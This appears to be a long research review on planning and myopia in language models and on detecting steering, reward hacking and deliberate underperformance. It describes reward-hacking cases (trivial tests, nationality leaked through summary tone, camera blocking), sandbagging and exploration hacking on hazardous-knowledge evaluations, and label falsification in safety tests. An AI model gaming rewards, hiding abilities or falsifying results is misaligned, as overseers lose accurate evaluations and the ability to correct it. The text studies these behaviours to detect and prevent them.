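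The procedure identified planning in 13 of the 60 tasks and improvisation in 11. The others had no clear label, sometimes because the later token already appeared in the prompt or because suppression reduced the output to nonsense. The base model, from before instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It often had a plan but followed the wrong one, or followed one of two competing plans. The sample is small, and the features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, so the autoencoders may fit the tuned model less well.

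Planning also varies between models. Earlier research found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the rhyme for the second line of a couplet before starting that line. Given the same first line, Gemma 2 rhymed successfully but chose its rhyming word only at the end. Ma and Rui tested 14 open models by replacing the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme 67 per cent of the time in the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion parameters, but at most 7 per cent of the time in the other 13 models. Readouts could also find rhyme information at the line break in the largest of those 13, but those models instead attended to the first line's rhyming word.

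### Why these plans are not sacrifices

The causal definitions exclude much of what counts as pre-caching. A feature satisfies Nainani and colleagues' definition only if suppressing it changes the next token, so a feature that the model stores purely for later positions would not qualify.

Hanna and Ameisen explicitly require a plan both to cause a later word and to shape the words that lead up to it. They consider a model that retrieves "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", before it has written "is". This would count as planning only if "Austin" helped to produce "is", which they think unlikely. The example closely resembles the Eiffel Tower one from the debate about myopia. Retrieving the word early is pre-caching if later positions use it, but it isn't a plan.

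Their main experiment shows how a plan can improve the present prediction. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an", because the word after that will be "accountant". They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Removing the features for "accountant" and similar planned words made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold made it more likely where a model had failed. These interventions are a causal version of gwern's comparison between the tiger and the orangutan.

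Nainani and colleagues' programming example works the same way. If the code needs a sorting rule, a comma is the correct next token, and a model without the plan would predict the comma less well. They didn't test whether any plan lowered the probability of the correct next token.

Hanna and Ameisen also found that the Qwen3 models rarely adapted the middle words of a couplet's second line to fit a planned rhyme. They suggest that such planning is hard to learn, so a model acquires it only after exhausting simpler ways to lower its loss. Teacher forcing may further reduce the pressure to plan, because the training text supplies the correct word, such as "an", even when the model fails to predict it.

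### Measuring how far a plan reaches

*Internal Planning in Language Models* measures planning without choosing particular tokens or features in advance. It compresses all the hidden states for a prompt, except those in the last layer, into one code from a fixed list. It does the same for the final hidden state behind each token of the answer. It then calculates the mutual information between the two codes, $A$ and $B$:

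$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The mutual information is zero if the codes are independent, and one bit if each code takes two equally likely values and one determines the other. The study divides each measurement by the largest in the same comparison, so the results show how information changes with distance but not the absolute amount of planning.

The researchers trained models with the GPT-3 Small architecture on artificial tasks. For sentences from an artificial grammar, the hidden states' information about later tokens fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. It stayed comparatively high when the task was finding a path through a graph. With paths of four nodes, the prompt's hidden states carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, perhaps because the model worked backwards from the goal. Models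 trained to predict several tokens at once showed no consistent difference from ordinary ones.

In each graph, two routes led to the goal and a third was a decoy. When the model answered correctly, the researchers compared the information about the correct route it didn't take with the information about the decoy.

| Path length and training | Information about unused route, relative to decoy | Accuracy |
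|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes, next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 nodes, several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 nodes, next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 nodes, several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the hidden states carried more information about the unused route than about the decoy. This doesn't necessarily mean the model considered both routes. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a hidden state may reveal valid alternatives simply because it encodes relations in the environment. Here, the prompt lists every connection in the graph, and a state that records which nodes connect to the goal will contain information about both correct routes.

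In the path task, preparing later tokens can also do little harm to present predictions. Every answer begins with the same start node, so the model can easily predict the first token while it works out the rest. The numbers in the prompt are mostly random, so extra computation would hardly help predict them. To show a trade-off, the experiment would need a first token that is hard but possible to predict, and a comparison with a model that didn't have to prepare the path.

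### False first steps

A model might also begin an answer badly and improve as it goes on. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, looked for this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They argue that because a prompt written by a person differs slightly from text the model would write, the model's early predictions are uncertain and rely on general expectations. As the model's own text accumulates, they argue, its predictions become more certain and it settles on a plan.

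In Yan and colleagues' first experiment, each model wrote 69 lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. They then used regression to predict later guesses from earlier hidden states. The fit was much worse for guesses further ahead, but at a fixed distance of eight tokens it improved as the list grew. Late in the lists, the hidden states accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in Llama's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

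This result may reflect repetition more than planning. The models always output their most probable token, which often leads to repeated patterns, and a repeating list is as predictable as 0, 2, 4, 6. Each regression also used thousands of hidden-state values but only 69 lists, so it may fit those lists better than it would fit new ones.

The task in the second experiment had a correct answer. Yan and colleagues showed each model 64 random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and asked it to continue the sequence. They then gave the model the 64 numbers it had produced and asked it to continue those. The table shows the average first number in each continuation for four of the seven distributions.

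| True mean | Llama, after real samples | Llama, after its own | Qwen, after real samples | Qwen, after its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.7 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 50.5 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 9.4 | 8.5 | 10.2 |
| 0 | −9.6 | −2.7 | −4.4 | −3.2 |
| −30 | −31.8 | −34.3 | −29.5 | −29.1 |

After real samples, the first number was often too low, and later numbers moved back towards the true mean. Llama's first number was usually more accurate after its own samples than after real ones, but it was less accurate when the mean was −30. For Qwen, none of the seven differences between the two conditions was statistically significant.

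These first steps are inaccurate, but nothing suggests that the inaccuracy helped the model later. Yan and colleagues attribute the poor start to the model's uncertainty. To show that the model sacrificed early accuracy for later accuracy, they would have to replace the first number with a more accurate one and find that the later numbers became worse, when they might just as easily improve.

### Turning evidence of a plan into evidence of a sacrifice

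The simplest extra measurement would be the next-token loss. Researchers could find a feature that serves later tokens, remove it at one position in ordinary human text, and record how the losses on the true tokens change at that position and afterwards. The loss would show whether a prediction improved, which the divergence in $Q$ can't show because it measures only change. These invented results illustrate three possibilities.

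| Change in present loss | Change in total later loss | What the feature does |
|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | +0.20 | Helps the present prediction and later ones |
| 0.00 | +0.20 | Helps later predictions without affecting the present one |
| −0.03 | +0.20 | Helps later predictions and gets in the way of the present one |

The third result would be direct evidence of a conflict. The loss varies a lot from token to token, so the measurement would need averaging over many positions. It would also need a comparison with the effect of removing random directions of the same size, because almost any disturbance to a hidden state affects the loss.

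Even the second result wouldn't rule out a sacrifice. Removing a feature leaves the other parameters unchanged, so the model can't use the freed capacity to predict the next token better. Researchers would have to retrain it for the present prediction alone, like Wu, Morris and Levine's local myopic model. They could train a second copy further on the ordinary loss for the same number of steps to measure how much improvement comes from extra training alone. If the retrained model improved more than this copy, especially at positions where the planning feature used to be active, the plan probably took capacity from the present prediction. Researchers could then let later positions read the retrained states to measure how much those positions had gained from the plan.

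The line break in a couplet would be a good place to try this with the largest Gemma 3 model. Ma and Rui have already shown that the model uses the rhyme information stored there. The model must also use the hidden state at the line break to predict the first word of the new line. That word is much less certain than the "is" after "The Eiffel Tower", so storing rhyme information could make the prediction less accurate.

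## Testing whether a model picks less likely tokens for their later effects

A model steers when it raises a token's probability above its best estimate because of what the token leads to. A model can store a rhyme at a line break without steering. Training can reward steering only if the model's choices affect what comes later.

### Why fixed text gives no reason to steer

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the first is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The second token is equally likely to be any of four tokens after A, but is always the same token after B. If a model predicts these probabilities correctly, its loss on the second token is 2 bits (using base-2 logarithms) after A and 0 bits after B.

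If the model states the true probabilities, its average loss is 0.971 bits on the first token and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 bits on the second. If it raises B to 90 per cent, its first-token loss becomes

$$-0.6\log_2 0.1 - 0.4\log_2 0.9 = 2.054$$

| Probability given to B | First-token loss, fixed text | Second-token loss, fixed text | Total, fixed text | Second-token surprise, model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
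| 40% | 0.971 | 1.2 | 2.171 | 1.2 |
| 45% | 0.978 | 1.2 | 2.178 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.054 | 1.2 | 3.254 | 0.2 |

On fixed text, the second-token loss is 1.2 bits in every row because the text contains A 60 per cent of the time whatever the model predicts, so favouring B only makes the first prediction worse. When the model writes the text itself, favouring B makes the difficult second token less common.

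The small shift in the 45 per cent row adds only 0.007 bits of surprise on fixed text but removes 0.1 bits from the model's own text. Near the true probabilities, the increase grows with the square of the shift, while the reduction grows in proportion to it. If training gave even a little weight to the predictability of the model's own text, the best prediction would lean slightly towards B. A test for steering therefore has to detect small shifts.

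Teacher forcing doesn't reward a model for how its predictions affect later text, so it favours what janus called consequence-blindness. A consequence-blind model can still produce far-sighted text. If it predicts chess moves accurately, it will predict a queen sacrifice that wins the game ten moves later, because a human player chose that move for its consequences.

The software that turns probabilities into text can also make a model appear to steer. Always taking the most probable next token would produce A. Beam search, which looks for the most probable whole text, would produce B, because B and its only continuation have a joint probability of 0.4, while each text that begins with A has a probability of 0.15. The model's predictions are the same in both cases, so a test should examine the probabilities as well as the finished text.

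### Training on the model's own text

A model that trains on text it wrote could lower its later loss by writing text that is easier to predict. But the next-token loss doesn't train it to do this, because the loss treats each text as fixed and only trains the model to match it.

Suppose the model writes many two-token texts and then trains on them. About 40 per cent begin with B, so on average the model's prediction stays the same. In small samples the share of B will drift by chance, and after enough rounds of writing and training, one of the two tokens will disappear. If each new model exactly matches the frequencies in its sample, B will be the one left 40 per cent of the time. This equals its original share, so its easy continuation gives it no advantage.

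Selection between models can reward steering even when no single gradient update does. If a developer retrains ten copies in this way and keeps the copy with the lowest loss on its own text, a copy that has drifted towards B will tend to be the one kept.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's behaviour changes the data it later receives. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by driving away users who are hard to predict, rather than by learning its users' tastes. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training.

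In the first of two small tests, a model predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, so predicting zero for each is best for the current step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and makes the next step easier.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward.

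| Previous move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defect | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating now, but 1 less at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent on only its immediate reward, so it should have learned to defect.

With ordinary gradient training, the learners almost never acted on the hidden incentive in either test. Population-based training runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. When this was added with large populations, the learners often gave up present performance for later gain, even though the measure of performance was the same and each learner's own updates still optimized only for present performance.

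The effect also appeared when selection took place after every step, so it does not depend on selection rewarding results over a longer period than a single update does. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a correlation was responsible. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation tends to go with the reward of 0 and defection with −0.5. The same correlation can also mislead Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, without any selection between learners. Q-learning learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs from a starting point the researchers had arranged, but it always learned to defect from ordinary starting points.

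To remove the incentive, the researchers moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. This brought cooperation close to its level under ordinary training in most settings, but with ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still reached 20 per cent.

In a simulated news recommender, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training but also changed the users' interests and the mix of users more. At accuracies below 60 per cent it changed them less, so only the stronger recommenders seem to have exploited these changes. Moving learners between environments did not help here. The simulation assumes that recommendations change users, so it can't show how large the effect is on a real service.

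These learners are tiny, and the agent in the prisoner's dilemma has only one parameter, but the mechanism could still apply to language models. Users' later messages depend on the model's earlier answers, so a developer who chooses between versions by how well they perform in long conversations may favour a version that leads users towards easy requests.

### How reinforcement learning changes the trade-off

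Reinforcement learning on whole answers rewards later effects directly. The model writes an answer, receives a reward $R$, and updates its parameters in the direction

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for each token it wrote. The same reward multiplies the gradient for every token in the answer. An early token that tends to lead to good answers therefore becomes more likely, even if the reward depends only on the ending.

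In the two-token example, suppose the reward is 1 for the token that always follows B and 0 for the four that can follow A. Training on this reward alone would push the probability of B towards 100 per cent. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, calculated with natural logarithms, the best balance between reward and penalty is to multiply each text's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is its reward, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of B rises from 40 to 83 per cent, and the first-token loss on the original text rises from 0.97 to 1.65 bits.

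Whether a model gives up present performance by picking a less likely token depends on how we measure performance. Pretraining scores each token separately, but when the reward covers a whole answer, the natural measure of a token is the average final reward after choosing it. By that measure, a less likely token that leads to a higher average reward is the better choice. Suppose "Wait" is an unlikely next word in human text but often leads a model to correct its working. Reinforcement learning on correct answers will make "Wait" more likely, which will raise the model's loss on human text without making it worse at its new task.

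An agent can trade present reward for later reward only if each step has its own reward. The prisoner's dilemma gives a reward at each step, so we can say that a cooperating agent gives up 0.5 now to gain 1 later.

Reinforcement learning still trains hidden states to prepare for later tokens, because the gradient for a later token's probability passes back through attention. It also adds a second way to train for later outcomes, through the tokens the model chooses. The experiments that measured the myopia gap and the local myopia bonus used only the next-token loss, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning makes models use more or less of their computation to prepare for later tokens.

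### A behavioural test from 2022

Murphy and Kinniment looked for steering in GPT-3 models that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. In a typical prompt, they asked the model to choose at random between two answers. Answer A was abusive and full of conspiracy theories, and answer B was a polite offer of help. They compared only the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. These labels are neutral, and a random choice should give them equal probabilities, so a preference for B might mean that the model was avoiding the text that would follow A.

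The experiment used 1,088 such prompts, with the options in different orders, and 1,122 control prompts in which both options were abusive or both were helpful. Three of the four fine-tuned models clearly preferred the label of the helpful answer, but the fourth, a version of Curie, did not. The original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference, and the fine-tuned models showed almost none on the control prompts. All the prompts came from about 32 sets of options and 25 templates, so the evidence is weaker than the number of prompts suggests.

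Murphy and Kinniment first took this as a sign of non-myopia but later saw another explanation. The abusive text is already in the prompt beside its label, so a model that optimizes only for the next token could have learned to avoid any label next to such text.

OpenAI's training method suggests another explanation. Most of these models were fine-tuned by ordinary prediction rather than reinforcement learning, on answers written by people and model answers that had received the top rating. In the two-token example, suppose raters keep every text that begins with B but only a quarter of those that begin with A. B then begins 0.4/(0.4 + 0.15), or 73 per cent, of the remaining texts, and a model that predicts those texts accurately will give B a probability of 73 per cent. The raters' choices already reflect the later effects, so the model can favour B just by imitating the texts they kept.

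A commenter on the post raised a related problem. If a prompt describes a conversation in which an AI never says anything offensive, an accurate predictor should avoid A, because A would make that description less likely to be true. Fine-tuning may lead a model to predict such conversations even when the prompt doesn't describe one.

Murphy and Kinniment planned a second experiment to separate these explanations. For some prompts, "A" or "B" alone would be a reasonable reply. Others would imply that the model should repeat the full answer. For instance, a prompt might say that a coin has come up heads or tails and that the model must repeat the whole corresponding answer. If a model avoided A more strongly when it would have to write out the abuse, they would count this as non-myopia. Their post describes the experiment as under way and gives no results.

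Even a positive result would be hard to interpret, because an accurate predictor of polite conversations would also avoid A more strongly when A commits the speaker to abuse. In the discussion, a commenter argued that we should call such a model myopic in all of these cases or in none. The comparison could show that expected later text affects the choice, but ordinary prediction can depend on it too, as when the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word.

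### Training each step without reward from later steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) changed how models are trained instead of looking for steering in a finished model. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of actions its designers would not want.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses each action $a_i$ to maximise its present reward plus all later rewards, which a factor $\gamma$ may discount:

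$$r_i + \sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i} r_j$$

Under MONA, it maximises only

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

where $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing the results of the action. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off later, but only if the overseer can foresee the benefit.

In the language-model experiments, a step is a piece of writing of up to 4,096 tokens. One reward covers the whole step, so training still credits a token for what follows it within that step. MONA therefore makes a model short-sighted only about later turns.

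The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In step one it wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and in step two it wrote code that had to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Two agents were trained with the same rewards, but the reward for the code also trained the test-writing under ordinary reinforcement learning and not under MONA. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was often writing one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less training reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

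In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues made the correct decision match nationality every time and match the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time. With rewards of 1 and −1, the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is about what the MONA agent scored. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher by conveying nationality through the tone of the summary, which was more negative for applicants it should reject. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

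The third experiment was Camera Dropbox, a small grid in which an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to deliver one box, but it can block the camera and deliver two. The table shows results from the released data, as reported in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026). It also includes Heath's own best result using an overseer that had to learn what to approve.

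| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Delivers one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

Of the three experiments, Camera Dropbox comes closest to sacrificing present reward. Any extra move to block the camera reduces the reward by 0.01 and delays the first point, and these moves raise it only when the second box goes in. In the programming task, ten copies of an easy test could score as well in step one as ten varied tests, so the ordinary agent gave up test coverage, which the reward did not measure. In the loan task, both agents almost entirely avoided the penalty for mentioning nationality, so the ordinary agent lost almost no reward in step one by using its strategy. An agent can therefore choose actions for their later effects without giving up any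 measured present reward.

Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to train an agent that started out always blocking the camera. The agent unlearned this strategy, so MONA had changed what training rewarded, not just which strategies the agent happened to try.

The protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and its score served as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to it.

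### The cost in capability

MONA will almost always earn less of the training reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. This is an advantage when the extra reward comes from cheating, as it did in all three experiments, but a disadvantage when a good strategy has benefits that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, and an overseer would probably not have approved it.

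MONA can produce an agent that performs better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the reward a human expert would go on to earn after it, then with perfect optimisation the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. The agent can do better because it chooses the best action at each step, which the expert may not do.

It is unclear how far an agent can get this way in practice. On the podcast AXRP (2025), the host, Daniel Filan, proposed training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgement, to see how far it could surpass that amateur. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, thought such a program might become significantly superhuman, because people can recognise good moves they would not have found, but he did not expect it to learn every exceptional move.

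Developers can recover some capability by letting the agent optimise over several steps. In Camera Dropbox, agents with longer horizons solved the task more reliably when the approval was noisy, but beyond some length they began to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could use a longer horizon before they started doing so. On a real task, developers wouldn't know in advance how many steps the shortest undesirable strategy takes.

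Heath's learned overseer had a different drawback, which was that the agent rarely delivered a box. The agent never blocked the camera, but an agent that can do very little has few chances to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setting once. More training might improve the agent's performance or bring the cheating back.

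For language models, the evidence still comes mainly from the two original two-step tasks. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (May 2026) leaves training over many turns to future work and suggests that reward hacking may become more pronounced there. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that modern agents often cheat, for example by hard-coding answers to the tests that check their work. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA would not prevent such cheating when it takes only one step. They advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, where they considered the loss of capability unnecessary, and presented it as preparation for more capable systems.

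### Separating steering from prediction

To recognise steering, we need to know what a model would predict without it, which we can only estimate for ordinary text. Murphy and Kinniment suggested looking for a token that rarely follows a common word but leads to very predictable text, such as a long run of the letter "a". A model that steers would give that token too much probability. But models often give rare tokens inaccurate probabilities, so the test would also need equally rare tokens with unpredictable continuations for comparison.

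Researchers could avoid the difficulty by training small models on artificial text based on the two-token example. B would have the easy continuation in the training text for half of the models, and A would have it for the other half. A's frequency in the text would be 60 per cent for both groups. The models are steering if they consistently give A a higher probability when A has the easy continuation, and not steering if the probability is the same in both groups.

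After reinforcement learning, a high probability for B is no longer enough to show that the model picks B for its later effects. The model may have learned only that B is a good thing to write, without considering what follows. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would begin some pretraining texts with a marker that swaps the continuations, so that A leads to the easy token and B to the four difficult ones. A would still come first 60 per cent of the time in both kinds of text. Researchers would then reward the easy token only in texts without the marker, and test the model on both kinds.

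| What the model has learned | Probability of B without the marker | Probability of B with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| To predict the original text | 40% | 40% |
| To favour B | High | High |
| To favour whatever leads to the easy token | High | Low |

Only the result in the last row would show that the model chooses a token for its expected effects. The marker doesn't change how often each token comes first, so prediction alone can't explain the switch.

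To turn this into a test of sacrifice, researchers could also give a reward of 0.3 for writing A in the texts without the marker and a reward of 1 for reaching the easy token. A model that chose B would then give up 0.3 now to gain 1 later. They could train a second group of models in which the reward for the second token doesn't affect how the first is trained, as MONA does for whole steps. If only the first group learned to choose B, the later reward would be the cause. The researchers would have to report every run, because keeping only the runs with the highest total reward would itself select for B, much as population-based training selected for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

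## Detecting deliberate underperformance

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues defined sandbagging as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. The main worry is sandbagging on tests for dangerous abilities. A model has an incentive to score low if it predicts that a high score would lead to retraining and its objectives favor avoiding that. If it does score low, its developers may release it with too few safeguards.

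Something similar could happen during training. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, define exploration hacking as strategically changing which behaviours one tries during reinforcement learning in order to influence the result. The training method they used, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

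Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If four attempts earn 0, 0, 0 and 1, $A_i$ is 1.73 for the successful attempt and −0.58 for the others. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so the rewards provide no training signal. Reinforcement learning therefore can't teach a behaviour that the model never tries.

Jang and colleagues' formal definition has two conditions. The first is that the model almost never produces the behaviour the developer wants on some training prompts. The second is that the model can produce that behaviour, as shown when a similar prompt or a small change to the parameters brings it out. Neither condition requires a motive, so a model that has simply failed to apply a skill to one kind of prompt could meet both.

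Both kinds of underperformance differ from pre-caching in where the later benefit comes from. In pre-caching, the benefit is part of the training loss, so gradient descent produces the trade-off whether or not the model has goals. Sandbagging requires the model to have a goal, such as staying in use, and the benefit may come weeks after the text ends.

### What a test has to show

To establish sandbagging, a test has to show that the model can do better, that it does worse in a particular setting, and that the difference depends on what the model expects its score to lead to. Suppose a model answers the same 400 questions under four prompts. The scores here are invented.

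| What the prompt says about the score | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Scores will go into a spreadsheet | 77% |
| High scores will lead to retraining | 68% |
| Low scores will lead to retraining | 81% |

The score of 80 per cent with no stated consequence shows what the model can do. The threat of retraining lowers it by 12 points, but a harmless remark about a spreadsheet also lowers it by 3, so some of the drop may come from having extra text in the prompt. The fairer comparison is between the 77 per cent scored with the harmless remark and the 68 per cent scored with the threat.

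Chance could also produce a difference. If the two scores came from separate sets of 400 questions, the standard error of the 9-point difference would be about 3.1 points. Asking the same questions in both conditions gives a more precise comparison. Suppose 52 questions went from right to wrong under the threat and 16 went from wrong to right. The net change is 36 questions, or 9 points, but its standard error is about 2.0 points, so chance is a poor explanation.

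The last row tests whether the score drops because any threat distracts the model. If so, the threat to retrain low scorers should lower the score too. Here it doesn't, which suggests that the model responds to the direction of the incentive. The researchers would still have to check how many of the wrong answers were open refusals, since a model that declines a dangerous question isn't hiding anything.

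This design fails if the model underperforms in all four settings, because then no score reflects its real ability. One remedy is to look for scores below chance, as psychologists do when they test whether patients are feigning memory loss. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, give or take 4. Someone who gets only 10 right is almost certainly recognising correct answers and avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so the test is a poor way to detect underperformance in such models.

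### Models told or trained to underperform

Much of the evidence that models deliberately underperform comes from models that were instructed to do so. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with earlier attempts to teach apes language, makes this criticism of the study by van der Weij and colleagues that introduced the term "sandbagging". Their prompt told the model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, although it gave the right answers under other instructions. This shows that a model can underperform selectively, but the goal came from the prompt.

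Current models can also underperform when told to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on 400 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, with three samples per question. When OpenAI told the model to underperform, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. The ability depends on the task as well as the model. When told to underperform, the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so on these questions but not on a software-engineering benchmark.

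Jang and colleagues went further by training the open model Qwen3-14B to underperform. One version wrote good code unless the problem imported a software library that safety testers often use. It passed about 65 per cent of the tests on problems without the import and about 20 per cent on problems with it. The researchers then tried to recover the ability by rewarding correct code in reinforcement learning. A version trained only a little to underperform improved to two or three times its initial score. A version trained more heavily kept its ability on problems without the import, but its score on problems with the import barely changed.

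In a second experiment, the model could use a search tool to answer biology questions, and a tag in the prompt marked some of the questions as part of an evaluation. Reinforcement learning improved its accuracy on the untagged questions but lowered it on the tagged ones, even though correct answers earned a higher reward in both cases.

Prompting a model to underperform had a much weaker effect than training it to do so. On a benchmark that asks for fast low-level code, a prompted model returned to its normal score within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while a model trained to underperform stayed well below that level for more than 500. Underperformance was also harder to sustain on tasks that give partial credit than on multiple-choice questions, because different attempts earn different rewards, which lets training reinforce the better ones.

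These experiments show that reinforcement learning can fail to uncover an ability that a model has. They provide little evidence about whether a model would come to hide an ability on its own, because the researchers supplied the behaviour. They also do not show that the trained models were pursuing a goal. A model can learn the habit of writing bad code after a particular import without any idea of what a good score would lead to.

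### Models told only about the consequences

In a more informative test, researchers describe the consequences and leave the choice to the model. *Lessons from a Chimp* recounts an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model scored lower than it did without this information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. It worked out the strategy itself, but the goal in the prompt gave it a reason to seek deployment.

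*Propensities Please* (2026) gave a model harmless data-analysis questions and told it that they measured its ability to falsify research. The prompt said that the model had already answered ten questions correctly, that developers would remove some of its capabilities if it answered one more correctly, and that it had to score low to remain deployed. The paper presents the test as evidence that a model might sandbag when it believes that oversight is effective, since a model that doubted the story would have no reason to score low. But telling a model that it must score low to stay deployed is close to instructing it to do so, and the model might read the prompt that way.

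Jang and colleagues varied how much help the prompt gave models. The fullest version told each model that it was in reinforcement learning, encouraged it to think strategically and gave it a way to underperform. With this prompt, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell by up to 58 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. When the prompt said only that the model was in training, most models answered honestly, refused, or gave deliberately wrong answers to avoid spreading harmful information.

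Those wrong answers are a form of sandbagging that nobody requested, though the motive probably comes from safety training. They resemble the over-cautious refusal of a harmless request more than an attempt to avoid retraining. The distinction matters less to an evaluator, because the score understates the model's ability either way.

In another version, 12 models had to find the information about their training by reading files. A separate language model judged 23.3 per cent of the trials with full information and 17.9 per cent of those with minimal information to be exploration hacking. With 240 trials per condition, these are 56 and 43 cases, a difference that chance could easily produce. The overall rate is harder to dismiss, and it seems to conflict with Jang and colleagues' conclusion that current models don't do this spontaneously. Their explanation is that many models reasoned about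 the training but didn't then underperform consistently. Resisting training takes consistency because GRPO needs only a few good attempts to reinforce. The classification also relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not give the real cause of a wrong answer.

### Unprompted cases

Few reports describe models underperforming without such a set-up, and none clearly meets all three requirements. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gave it a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified no data in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm the welfare of models.

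If the explanation had made no difference, we would expect about 34 falsifications in those 20,000 runs, so the behaviour evidently depended on what the prompt said about consequences. Falsifying labels is a way of doing a task badly on purpose, but the control runs show only that giving the model a reason to be accurate stopped the falsification. They don't show what the model gained from it in the other runs, or whether it expected to gain anything.

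The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research in simulated work at an AI company and found no sabotage. However, Apollo found that 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples contained remarks about being in a test at one of the highest reasoning settings, and 50.6 per cent did at the highest. Apollo therefore considers the low rate of bad behaviour weak evidence in either direction.

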